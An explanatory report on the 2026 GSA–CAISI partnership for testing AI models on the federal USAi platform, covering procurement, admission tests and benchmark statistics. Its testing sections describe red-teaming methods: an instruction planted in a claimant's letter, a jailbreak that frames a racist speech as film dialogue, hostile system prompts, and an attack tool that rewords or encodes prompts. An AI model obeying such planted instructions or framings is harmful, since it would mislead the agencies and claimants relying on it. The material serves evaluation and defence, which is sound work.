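# The GSA and CAISI partnership to evaluate AI models for US federal agencies

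## What GSA and CAISI agreed in March 2026

On 18 March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced that they would work together on testing AI models for federal agencies. GSA buys goods and runs shared services for the rest of the government. CAISI is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Under the agreement, CAISI supplies tools and advice on testing methods. GSA uses them on USAi, a shared platform where agency staff can try, compare and use models from several companies.

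An agency that wants to give a model to its staff has to judge whether the model does the work well enough and safely enough. It can test the model itself, at its own expense, or rely on GSA, which has offered to test models for other agencies. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, said in a webinar in October 2026 that the usual alternative is "a lot of government agencies solving the same problems over and over". According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), Palmer said GSA takes care of buying and testing so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key". The quality of GSA's testing matters more as more agencies rely on it.

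### GSA, OneGov and USAi

GSA oversees more than $110 billion in products and services through federal contracts, according to its August 2025 release on the launch of USAi. It offers AI to agencies by two separate routes, OneGov and USAi, and the agreement with CAISI concerns USAi.

In April 2025 GSA started OneGov, a programme in which it negotiates discounts with technology companies as though the whole government were one customer. By January 2026 more than a dozen companies had signed deals, including Microsoft, SAP and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OneGov deals helping expand agencies’ AI adoption, GSA official says* (2026). On its page for AI buyers, GSA lists Google's Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency until February 2027. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise comes with 50% off tokens (the small units of text companies use to measure usage) until December 2028, and Anthropic's Claude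 Enterprise with 40% off until January 2029. An agency that takes one of these offers gets the company's own product, in most of these cases through a reseller.

GSA launched its own platform, USAi, in August 2025 as a free "evaluation suite" for generative AI (systems that produce text, code and the like), and began charging for it in September 2026. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described its parts to FedTech (2025). Employees type questions into a chatbot that gives access to several companies' models. An application programming interface (API) lets an agency's software send work to a model automatically, for example to process a large batch of documents. Managers use a console to control who has access and to compare models. According to USAi's *Drive strategic decisions with AI usage insights*, the console also shows costs and telemetry (automatically recorded data on how people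 use the system), and includes the USAi team's own tests of performance, accuracy and safety.

GSA decides which models go on the platform. GovCIO's *USAi Platform Breaks Down Barriers to AI for Federal Workforce* reports that officials described the agency as a "curator of sorts" and lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. USAi's *Accelerating trusted SI adoption across government* says the API on offer in November 2026 connected to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. So GSA was already choosing and testing models when it signed with CAISI, and the agreement adds outside expertise to that work.

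The agreement covers only one of the two routes by name. Both agencies tied their announcements to USAi, and neither mentioned OneGov. An agency that orders ChatGPT Enterprise from a reseller doesn't have to use the USAi console, so its staff would see the joint work only if they looked for it or read the general guidance that GSA and NIST have promised to write.

### CAISI, its names and its mandate

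CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. The United States and the United Kingdom each created an AI safety institute during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stay inside NIST. The Commerce Department described the renamed body as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research.

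On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported. NIST's topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name was in use by 12 October, when Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the center's senior officials.

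The new vocabulary can mislead because AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, whereas federal web pages since September have used "SI" for whatever "AI" meant before. Agencies also use the new terms inconsistently. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. NIST's page for CAISSI has a news item headed "CAISI Assessment". This report uses CAISI from here on, as the March documents do.

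CAISI's mandate, set out on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is mostly about national security and competition with other countries. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what their models can do, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. It also helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, and argues against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. The mandate gives CAISI no power to compel a company to submit a model or to stop anyone from using one.

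Under its mandate, CAISI is to work with other federal bodies on evaluation methods, including the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. The wording permits work with GSA but does not name it, and it does not mention ordinary office work. The March agreement therefore takes CAISI some distance from its usual questions, such as whether a model could help someone break into a network, and toward questions such as whether it summarises a benefits file correctly. Some methods carry over, such as running models under identical conditions and scoring them consistently, but the agencies that do the work have to supply the tasks and the knowledge of what counts as a good answer.

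CAISI's testing also needed a clearer connection to federal buying. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit with a cutoff of 27 August 2026, credited CAISI with a working evaluation function because it had published several assessments, but found no public evidence of how agencies use the findings when they buy. The agreement with GSA, made five months before the cutoff, is the most direct link between testing and buying that either body has announced.

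### The basic terms of testing

An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system does, how well, and how safely. Suppose a benefits agency wants a model to summarise letters from claimants.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The agency might take 500 old letters, have experienced staff list the facts that a good summary of each must contain, and count how many of those facts each model's summaries include. Every model gets the same letters and scoring rule, so the scores are comparable. It is harder to tell how well the scores predict performance on next year's letters.

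Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might plant an instruction in a claimant's letter telling the model to mark the claim as urgent, then check whether the model follows it. A benchmark would miss this weakness if none of its letters contained planted instructions.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take actions over many steps. If the benefits model can also open the case file, look up past payments and draft a reply, it is an agent. Testers then have to check its intermediate steps as well as the final reply, because an error in the payment lookup can affect every later step. FedScoop reported that Palmer said at the October webinar that such systems were becoming common.

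The agency needs pre-deployment testing to choose between models, and can run it under controlled conditions before a system enters real work. After that, the letters change, staff start to trust the summaries and read the originals less, and the company may update the model. Only post-deployment testing, which measures the system in use, will catch these changes.

Neither agency used the words "red-teaming" or "agent" in announcing the agreement, or said whether GSA will get help with either. Work on both could fall under the promised methods for testing security and functionality, and CAISI has published research on cheating in evaluations of agents.

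### What the two announcements promise

The two agencies' releases describe the agreement slightly differently. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) refers to a signed memorandum of understanding, a document setting out how two bodies intend to cooperate. GSA's release calls the agreement a "joint effort" and does not mention a memorandum. Together, the releases contain six promises.

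| Promise | GSA release | NIST release |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and advice on method | CAISI provides both, to help GSA evaluate advanced models | CAISI helps GSA and partner agencies develop methods for testing performance, security and functionality |
| Choosing and interpreting benchmarks | CAISI helps GSA do this | No mention |
| Hands-on tests in federal workflows | CAISI helps GSA conduct them | The methods are to work within users' real workflows on USAi |
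| Guidelines and checklists for other agencies | GSA and NIST create both | Guidelines, but no checklists |
| Guidelines for testing before deployment | Implied: the stated aim is better testing before agencies use a system | Explicit |
| Tools for measuring performance after deployment | No mention | Explicit: agencies measure against their own missions |

The largest difference is in the last row. GSA described work that ends when a model goes into use, while NIST added tools that agencies can use to keep measuring performance afterwards. Those tools are probably the more valuable promise for an agency, because a test on USAi cannot reproduce its caseload and the agency will remain responsible for the model long after choosing it. That promise is also harder to keep, because measuring performance in use requires a record of the model's output and a way to tell whether it was right. Many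 offices do not currently check even human work systematically.

GSA wrote about selecting and interpreting benchmarks, which suggests choosing from existing tests. Neither release commits CAISI to building a new benchmark from federal tasks. Hands-on testing in real workflows would still be needed to find out whether a model that scores well on a general benchmark can do a particular job.

Both releases are the parties' own summaries of the memorandum and don't include its text. They name the kinds of products the parties promised, but give no deadline, budget or list of models to test first. The memorandum itself may include these terms.

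### The passages of the AI Action Plan behind the agreement

Both agencies presented the agreement as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, the policy recommendations that the White House issued in July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page lists two relevant chapters, "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem" and "Accelerate AI Adoption in Government". AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text.

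The plan's evaluations chapter recommends that NIST, including CAISI, publish guidelines and resources for federal agencies to conduct their own evaluations. Of the plan's recommendations, this is the one the agreement most clearly serves, through its guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST also used the plan's phrase about agencies' "distinct missions and operations" to describe the post-deployment tools. The White House wanted agencies to be able to evaluate systems both for their missions "and for compliance with existing law", but neither release includes a commitment on legal compliance. An agency that uses a model to help decide who gets a benefit will have to consider the law as well as accuracy.

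The same chapter recommends support for "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models". NIST wrote in its release that the plan gives this task to CAISI, but that line of the plan doesn't name CAISI. It gives the lead to NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies. The difference is small because CAISI is part of NIST, but it shows that the White House had in mind a broader research effort than one centre helping one platform. Three more of the chapter's recommendations are outside the agreement as announced: twice-yearly meetings of agencies and researchers under CAISI, secure testbeds for trying out AI systems, and work on measurement through NIST's AI consortium.

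In the plan's chapter on adoption, the White House asked GSA to manage an "AI procurement toolbox" that would let any agency easily choose among several models while complying with privacy, data governance and transparency laws. NIST called USAi a "centralized procurement toolbox". The Wilson Center counted USAi and OneGov as parts of the toolbox that GSA had delivered, but found limited evidence that it improves the quality of what agencies buy. The agreement therefore combines the plan's evaluation and procurement work, which the White House had set out separately.

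The adoption chapter also calls for a mandate that all employees whose work could benefit from frontier language models, the most capable general models, get access to them as far as practicable. Providing models quickly will sometimes conflict with testing them carefully, and the plan gives no rule for when testing should take priority.

### Who evaluates, and who decides

GSA is responsible for evaluating the models, with CAISI as its adviser. According to the GSA release, CAISI's part is to supply GSA with tools and advice for its evaluations, and to help it choose benchmarks, make sense of the scores and try models out in practice. NIST's account also describes CAISI's role as helping GSA and its partner agencies develop methods.

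Some press coverage blurred who is responsible for the testing. Hansen, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that CAISI itself would select the benchmarks and conduct the hands-on tests. Washington Technology's *GSA, NIST partner to craft evaluation standards for AI tools* placed the partnership inside CAISI and spoke of developing standards, whereas the two agencies listed tools, guidelines and checklists. The releases describe testing as GSA's responsibility. CAISI staff may well run some tests alongside GSA, which the releases do not rule out. But nothing in them indicates that a model on USAi has passed a CAISI inspection, though a reader of either article could easily think so.

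The GSA and NIST releases don't make the evaluation results binding. They give CAISI no veto over which models GSA puts on USAi, set no minimum score for inclusion, and don't require agencies to follow the findings or even read them. An agency could therefore deploy a model even after seeing a poor result for its kind of work.

There is a decent case for letting each agency set its own pass mark. A model that is fine for drafting press releases may be unfit for sorting disability claims, so a single pass mark would be too strict for one task or too lax for the other. Each agency also knows its own work and is responsible for it. The arrangement is also close to what the White House had asked of NIST. In the summer of 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, said that NIST should concentrate on standards and a common framework for evaluation, and leave metrics for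 particular sectors to industry, Hansen reported. Under the arrangement, CAISI provides common methods, while GSA and the agencies supply the tasks.

The case against this arrangement starts with GSA's reasons to want agencies to use the models it judges. GSA negotiates the discounts, runs the platform and collects a fee for it, and its stated goal in the release was to help agencies adopt AI "faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". This doesn't make its tests wrong, but CAISI is an adviser without a veto and can do little if GSA sets aside an unwelcome result. Publishing the results would be the obvious remedy, because agencies and outsiders could then see what GSA found and what it did next.

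Little was public in March about how the evaluations would work. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, a GSA spokesman did not reply to questions about the agency's current evaluation practices, what the scoring rubric would look like and whether the assessments would be public. FedScoop also could not establish whether the tests would look for the "ideological biases" that President Trump had targeted in an earlier order. At the time, GSA was circulating a draft contract clause that would let the government test suppliers' systems for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", but it did not connect the clause to its work with CAISI.

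## How GSA tests a model before it enters USAi

GSA had been testing models for USAi for at least seven months when CAISI joined in March 2026. GSA officials described the procedure most fully around the platform's launch in August 2025, and details may have changed since. GSA runs three evaluations on a model, and an internal board considers the results. Agencies on the platform can then see GSA's findings when choosing which models to use.

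### The three admission evaluations

GSA reaches the models through three commercial cloud services, Microsoft's Azure, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, Whitman said in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok*. It therefore tests the model itself rather than the developer's public chatbot, which may have extra instructions and filters. GSA also depends on what the cloud services sell. For instance, it gained a way to study xAI's Grok 3 when Azure began to offer the model.

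GSA evaluates a model's safety, performance and resistance to attack before any agency can try it on USAi, an official said in FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies*. The safety evaluation checks, for example, whether the model produces hate speech, and the performance evaluation measures how well it answers questions. The official described the red-teaming, which measures resistance to attack, as a test of "durability". The safety evaluation and red-teaming overlap but can give different results. A model may refuse a plain request for a racist speech, then write one when the tester presents it as dialogue for a film.

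Whitman said another reason for testing is to see whether models perform as their makers advertise to federal agencies. It makes sense for a buyer to check this, since a company chooses which of its own results to publish.

The best public clue to how the red-teaming works is a tool called ViolentUTF. FedScoop found a version of it in GSA's public code repository. It also found that a related project by the same GSA-affiliated programmer referred to GSAi, the internal chatbot from which USAi grew. Nguyen (2025), a federal employee not writing on the government's behalf, describes the tool in *Demo*. A tester picks a model and a set of prompts. The software can alter the prompts (for example by rewording or encoding them), send them to the model, score the replies and keep a record. It combines two open-source attack kits, Microsoft's PyRIT and Nvidia's Garak, and has a graphical interface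 so that compliance officers and other non-programmers can run attacks. Nguyen reported that a large government department was using it on a flagship AI product, but did not name the department. GSA could plausibly have used ViolentUTF when deciding whether to admit models to USAi, but neither the paper nor FedScoop's reporting establishes that it did.

### Why GSA changes the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model's deployer places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. A benefits agency might use one to tell a model to answer only questions about benefits and never to guess whether a claimant qualifies. Models generally give these instructions more weight than what the user types, so a few lines can greatly change their behaviour. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic replies after someone apparently added a line to its system prompt telling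 it to "not shy away" from certain claims.

Whitman said GSA first tests a model with no system prompt, to see how it behaves "in a neutral fashion". It then adds an ordinary system prompt, and finally a "negative" one, meant to bring out bad behaviour. In a hypothetical comparison, GSA might send two models the same 200 requests for hateful text under each condition and count the hateful replies.

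| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 12 | 2 |
| Ordinary system prompt | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile system prompt | 90 | 6 |

The run without a system prompt shows the tendencies that the developer trained into the model. Comparing it with the ordinary run isolates the effect of the deployer's instructions, which cut Model A's hateful replies from 12 to 1. Comparing the ordinary run with the hostile one shows how much protection is left if someone tampers with the instructions or writes a line badly. Model A is safe only as long as its instructions are good, but an agency could not tell this from the ordinary run alone, where the two models look equally safe.

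The same comparison is worth making on harmless requests. A strict system prompt can make a model refuse legitimate ones, such as a request to summarise a complaint about a hate crime, and a test that counts only hateful replies would miss these refusals.

The results of the ordinary run apply only to the instructions that GSA tested. GSA built its own system prompts and guardrails (automatic limits on what a model will accept or produce) into the USAi chatbot, according to GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*. An agency that connects its own software through the API will normally write its own instructions. For that agency, the runs with no prompt and a hostile prompt are probably more informative, and it would need to repeat the ordinary run with its own instructions. "Neutral" is also only approximate, because a cloud service may put a content filter around a model, and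 GSA would then be measuring the model and the filter together.

### The safety board and approval by family

After the tests, GSA decides whether to approve whole "families" of models, which are groups of related models from one company. "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets," Whitman told FedScoop. For example, he said, GSA would evaluate Grok 3 and Grok 4 together, then ask its safety board whether the family met the board's standards.

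It is unclear whether the board that approves model families is GSA's SI Oversight Committee or a separate group. GSA (2025), a directive on GSA's own use of AI, required an AI Safety Team with members from fields such as data science, privacy and security to apply a standard risk rubric and record its decisions and the reasons for them. GSA has since renamed the team twice, and by October 2026 it was the SI Oversight Committee, according to GSA's *SI governance*. But the directive, which GSA (2026) replaced a week before the agreement with CAISI, had the team judge uses of AI inside GSA, and did not mention model families or admission to a platform for other agencies. An official had also told FedScoop that the safety teams for USAi were specific to the platform. It is therefore uncertain whether the duty to record reasons applies to the board's decisions.

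Approving whole model families has practical advantages. Whitman complained in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief* (2025) that "every week" there was a new model that might outperform the others. A board that had to meet over every minor update would leave agencies using old models. Related models also tend to share training data and safety methods, so a good result for one is some evidence that the next will do well.

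Approval of a model family is weaker evidence about a new model than a test of that model. A developer can change the training data and safety methods between versions, and may sell a small, cheap model under the same family name as a large one. A family approval could then cover a model that is less accurate, or easier to manipulate with a hostile prompt, than the ones GSA examined. This risk is small if GSA tests every new model and uses the family only as a convenient unit for the board's decision. If approval passes automatically to later versions, agencies may be relying on tests of a different model. GSA planned to test both Grok models before going to the board, which is consistent with testing every model, but it does not appear to have published a rule for later versions.

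### What an agency sees on the platform

Once a model is on USAi, an agency's administrators can view GSA's evaluations and compare models on cost, speed, usability and bias, officials told FedScoop at the launch. Agencies can also run standard sets of tests, compare models' answers side by side and export the results for internal review or outside audit, according to Whitman (2025), in *AI strategies and compliance plan*. The export function could be valuable because it would let an auditor check a decision against the figures the agency had at the time.

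David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said in FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025) that the platform tells users which models have the highest and lowest bias scores. He said the testing draws on NIST controls and commercial tools, and that GSA applies these analyses while people are using the models. He did not say which kinds of bias the scores reflect. One test might compare a model's answers about politicians of different parties, and another might submit the same job application under different names. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second, so an agency that screens job applicants would need to know which one the score reflects.

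GSA also asks employees to rate the answers they get, and uses the ratings to rank the companies that provide the models, Shive said in FedScoop's *GSA AI chief says USAi has become like ‘code development’ between agencies*. Agencies can see which model does best on each kind of question, such as acquisition, facilities or technology. These ratings are closer to real work than a general test is, but a user who doesn't know the right answer may rate a fluent wrong one highly.

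Each agency gets its own copy of USAi, with its own telemetry. Shive told FedScoop that GSA deliberately keeps these records separate and has no access to another agency's. In Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026), Whitman said that the data agencies put into the tools are private to them, but that GSA works with information on which agencies adopt which tools, for what purposes, with how many users and with what results. The two accounts are compatible if GSA sees summaries and not conversations. It is unclear from Shive's remark about ranking companies whether the ratings come from all agencies or only from GSA's own staff.

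The separation protects agencies' sensitive material, but it also means that GSA's testers won't learn of most failures in use unless an agency reports them. If a model starts to misread a certain form at a benefits agency, the evidence is in that agency's records. In its own copy of USAi, GSA keeps full prompts and answers for 30 days, after which only redacted versions remain for analysis, according to a privacy assessment (GSA, 2026). If other agencies follow the same schedule, an agency that discovers an error two months later may not be able to see exactly what the model was asked.

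### What GSA has not published

GSA has described the kinds of tests it runs, but it does not appear to have published the test questions, the system prompts it uses in testing, the models' scores, the passing scores or the board's decisions. Administrators may be able to see some of this inside the console. In August 2025, GSA spokespeople did not answer FedScoop's questions about whether the agency was testing for misinformation, or whether it was looking at systems such as China's DeepSeek, which many agencies have banned.

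Some code is public, but not enough to reproduce an admission decision. GSA's repository held the ViolentUTF-API project when FedScoop looked, but Nguyen kept the paper's repository private and asked readers to request access. Even with the full code, readers would not know which prompts GSA chose or how many failures it would accept.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test uses more prompts. If a model gives no hateful reply to 300 representative requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 requests with no hateful reply, that limit falls to about 1 in 1,000. For an agency that plans to process a million letters, those limits correspond to about 10,000 and 1,000 hateful replies.

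Developers could train their models on published test questions, which would raise the scores without improving the models, and attackers could learn from a published list of successful attacks. Neither risk is a good reason to withhold the number of questions, the pass marks or a summary of the results. Whitman told Nextgov/FCW in February 2026 that GSA owed the public "some transparency" and would release a report on USAi's first six months. But he described it as an account of how agencies use the platform and whether it works, which is different from the models' test results.

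### How far the tests can support a decision

The main strength of GSA's testing is that every model on USAi is supposed to go through the same three evaluations, so agencies can compare products from competing companies without relying on the companies' marketing. GSA can also repeat the tests when a new version comes out. Small agencies gain most from sharing the work, and one told GSA that it could not have had such capabilities without USAi.

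The tests are a much weaker guide to how well a model will do a particular job. A model that answers general questions well and withstands common attacks may still leave the decisive date out of a claimant's letter. Specialised tests can expose such gaps. Nguyen gives the example of an exercise with ViolentUTF in which 21 models read descriptions of fictional employees and answered multiple-choice questions about whether those employees would follow security rules. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, got only about 51% right overall, and models differed sharply from one kind of question to another. Those models are long out of date, and the score has no bearing on what USAi offers now. The exercise is still useful because it revealed variation between tasks that a single general score would have hidden.

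Soon after the launch, Whitman acknowledged that USAi is "meant for a general-purpose application" and that there are many "niche use cases" it would not suit or GSA would not prioritize, FedScoop reported. According to FedTech, the console measures suitability for specific agency uses, but the agency must supply the tasks.

GSA says it never meant its tests to be sufficient on their own. Shive told FedScoop that the scores give users "a foundation or baseline", and that each agency is responsible for deciding what risk it will accept. GSA doesn't treat admission to USAi as sufficient for its own systems either. According to Whitman, an AI system at GSA must be tested in its real context before it goes into production, and a high-impact use also needs an independent evaluation plan.

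That is the right division of responsibility, but it puts the greatest burden on the agencies least able to do the work. A small agency that joined USAi because it lacked AI staff will probably also lack people who can design a test. It may assume that any model on the platform is fit for any purpose. To make a risk decision, it needs to know what GSA tested, how the model failed and which questions the agency must still answer itself.

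### Where CAISI's help would change the procedure

In September 2025, Whitman wrote that GSA was preparing joint evaluations with CAISI, which he still called NIST's AI Safety Institute, and with the red-teaming initiative of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The evaluations would cover bias, robustness and resistance to attack, and USAi users would be able to build the resulting tests into their own work. The March agreement looks like the CAISI part of that plan.

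CAISI's promised help with benchmarks would mostly affect the performance evaluation in GSA's existing procedure. CAISI could advise GSA on whether a test is hard enough to separate the models and whether the gap between two scores is larger than chance would produce. Its security testing methods could also strengthen the red-teaming, which is closer to CAISI's usual work.

The promised hands-on tests in real federal workflows would add a step missing from the admission procedure, between a model's approval for the platform and its use by an agency. For the benefits agency, this would mean running the model on the agency's own letters with its own system prompt. The guidelines and checklists could help agencies without specialists do the same. After deployment, the measurement tools that NIST (2026) promised could detect failures that GSA cannot see without access to an agency's records.

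The announced terms do not address approval by family. CAISI could still improve that step through its advice on method. For example, it could recommend that GSA rerun all three evaluations on every new version and send the family back to the board if any result falls below a set threshold.

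## How a benchmark score is produced and how far it can be trusted

CAISI published its advice on benchmarks in two documents, both a few weeks before it signed the agreement with GSA. It released NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, as a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, is a finished report, which CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory announced on 19 February in NIST's *New Report*.

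Both documents are voluntary, and GSA does not appear to have said whether its admission tests follow either one. CAISI wrote the 800-2 draft mainly for technical staff. In it, CAISI suggested that automated benchmarks, in which software asks a model questions and marks the answers, may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. This description fits the small agencies on USAi fairly well. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science referred readers to the draft for advice on testing AI agents (NAAIMES, 2026).

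### From a decision to a score

Suppose again that a benefits agency wants a model to summarise claimants' letters. Under CAISI's draft, it would start with the decision the test has to inform. "Should caseworkers get summaries from Model A or Model B, given that they will still read the letter before deciding a claim?" is a much better question than "Is this model good at summarising?" because it helps settle what counts as a serious error. Average quality is probably the right thing to measure if caseworkers check every summary, but if nobody checks, the agency should worry more about the rare summary that omits an appeal deadline. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents told CAISI that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

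The agency then chooses a benchmark. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reported that CAISI advises evaluators to name the ability they want to measure and to state whether the benchmark measures it directly or is a proxy. A test that uses the agency's own letters measures almost directly how well a model summarises them. A public reading-comprehension test is a proxy that is easy to run, but the agency would need some reason to think that models which do well on it also summarise letters well.

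Next, the testers fix the wording of the prompt, the tools the model can use, and its budget of text, time and money. For agents, they also fix the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its steps, and a rule for when to stop. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) lists these among the settings that CAISI covered.

CAISI wants settings that produce results comparable between models and applicable to real use, keep costs reasonable, and let each model perform at its best. These aims conflict. Giving both models the same prompt makes them easier to compare, but the prompt may suit one better. Tuning a prompt for each model takes more work and can lead to disputes about whether both got equal effort. An agency that tests with its own production prompt should probably rerun part of the test with the prompt reworded, to see whether the ranking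 holds. The Princeton researchers thought CAISI had understated this problem. They found that AI agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when someone phrased the same request differently.

The testers run the benchmark, preferably more than once, and look for bugs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. The Princeton group ran each task five times in a study of 14 leading models. They found that accuracy rose steadily across releases from early 2024 to late 2025, while reliability (which combines consistency, robustness and the ability to predict one's own failures) barely improved. They called the findings preliminary, and the study used only a few benchmarks. Newer models may well do better, but an agency can't assume that a more accurate model is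 also more consistent.

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, such as the date of a hearing, but scoring a summary requires a rule. The agency might pass any summary that contains every fact on its staff's list, and use software or another model to check. Finally, it reports the share of passes with a margin of error, the settings and, ideally, the result for each letter. CAISI also encourages evaluators to release transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did.

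### Accuracy on these questions and on others like them

A score of 82% on 200 letters could mean that the model does that well on those particular letters, or that it would do about that well on all letters like them. NIST calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The agency mostly cares about generalized accuracy, since it has already dealt with the 200 old letters.

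Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model gets question $i$ right on any one run. For a benchmark of $n$ questions,

$$A_{\text{benchmark}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{generalized}} = E[p]$$

where $E[p]$ is the average over the whole class of questions from which the $n$ came. The natural estimate of both is the same number, the share of right answers. The uncertainty differs. If the testers run every question $K$ times, the standard errors (roughly, how far an estimate typically falls from the true value) are

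$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

Here $W$ is the average of $p(1-p)$, which measures how inconsistent the model is on the same question, and $B$ is the variance of $p$ across questions. The formula for generalized accuracy has the extra term because a different set of 200 letters might have been easier or harder.

If a model scores 82% and always gets the same 164 letters right and the same 36 wrong, $W$ is zero. The testers then know its benchmark accuracy exactly, so running the test again would add nothing. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 2.7 points, which only more letters can reduce. If the model instead has an 82% chance of success on every letter, $B$ is zero, and running each letter five times cuts the standard error from 2.7 points to 1.2.

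The two cases also call for different precautions. If the 36 failures are all handwritten letters, the agency can send handwritten letters to staff, but if any letter can fail on any day, the agency must either check everything or accept the errors. NIST found a milder version of this contrast. The models it tested averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the table problems produced more consistent results from run to run but more variation from one problem to the next.

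Many evaluators report one percentage without specifying whether it means benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. To estimate the error, they often divide the standard deviation of the question scores by $\sqrt{n}$. According to NIST, this gives a valid margin of error for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed benchmark even when there is only weak evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

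NIST's main proposal in 800-3 is to use generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i$$

where $a_j$ is the ability of model $j$ and $d_i$ the difficulty of question $i$. Evaluators estimate all the abilities and difficulties together. When NIST tried the method on 22 models and three public benchmarks, it got similar estimates of generalized accuracy with smaller margins of error. The method needs more assumptions about the data, although evaluators can check some of them.

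It can also help find bad questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for models. People and models may struggle with different things, or the labels may have been wrong. An agency comparing two models on 200 letters would gain little from this kind of analysis, but GSA could gain more because it puts many models through the same tests.

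### Whether a gap of four points is real

Suppose Model A gets 86% of the 200 letters right and Model B gets 82%. If each model had answered its own separate sample of letters, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times 0.14}{200} + \frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 0.037$$

or 3.7 points. The 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from about −3 to 11 points. That is too vague to be of much use.

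But both models read the same letters, and the agency can compare them letter by letter.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 158 | 14 |
| **Model A wrong** | 6 | 22 |

On 180 letters the models did equally well or equally badly. Only the other 20 show which is better. Score each letter +1 if only Model A is right, −1 if only Model B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 4 points, and its standard error is

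$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left[\frac{14+6}{200} - \left(\frac{14-6}{200}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. Pairing helps because a letter that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the luck in the choice of letters cancels out. The 95% interval now runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. It still includes zero. A coin gives the same intuition: if the models were equally good, each of the 20 letters would be a fair toss, and a split of 14 to 6 or worse in either direction would turn up about 12% of the time.

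With 2,000 letters and the same proportions, only Model A would be right on 140 and only Model B on 60. Using ten times as many letters divides the standard error by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

| | 200 letters | 2,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error, separate samples | 3.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 95% interval, separate samples | −3.2 to 11.2 | 1.7 to 6.3 |
| Standard error, paired | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
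| 95% interval, paired | −0.3 to 8.3 | 2.6 to 5.4 |

The larger test leaves little doubt that Model A does better on letters of this kind, but the agency wouldn't need all 2,000. If the true gap is 4 points and the models disagree about as often as they do here, a test of around 480 letters would have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

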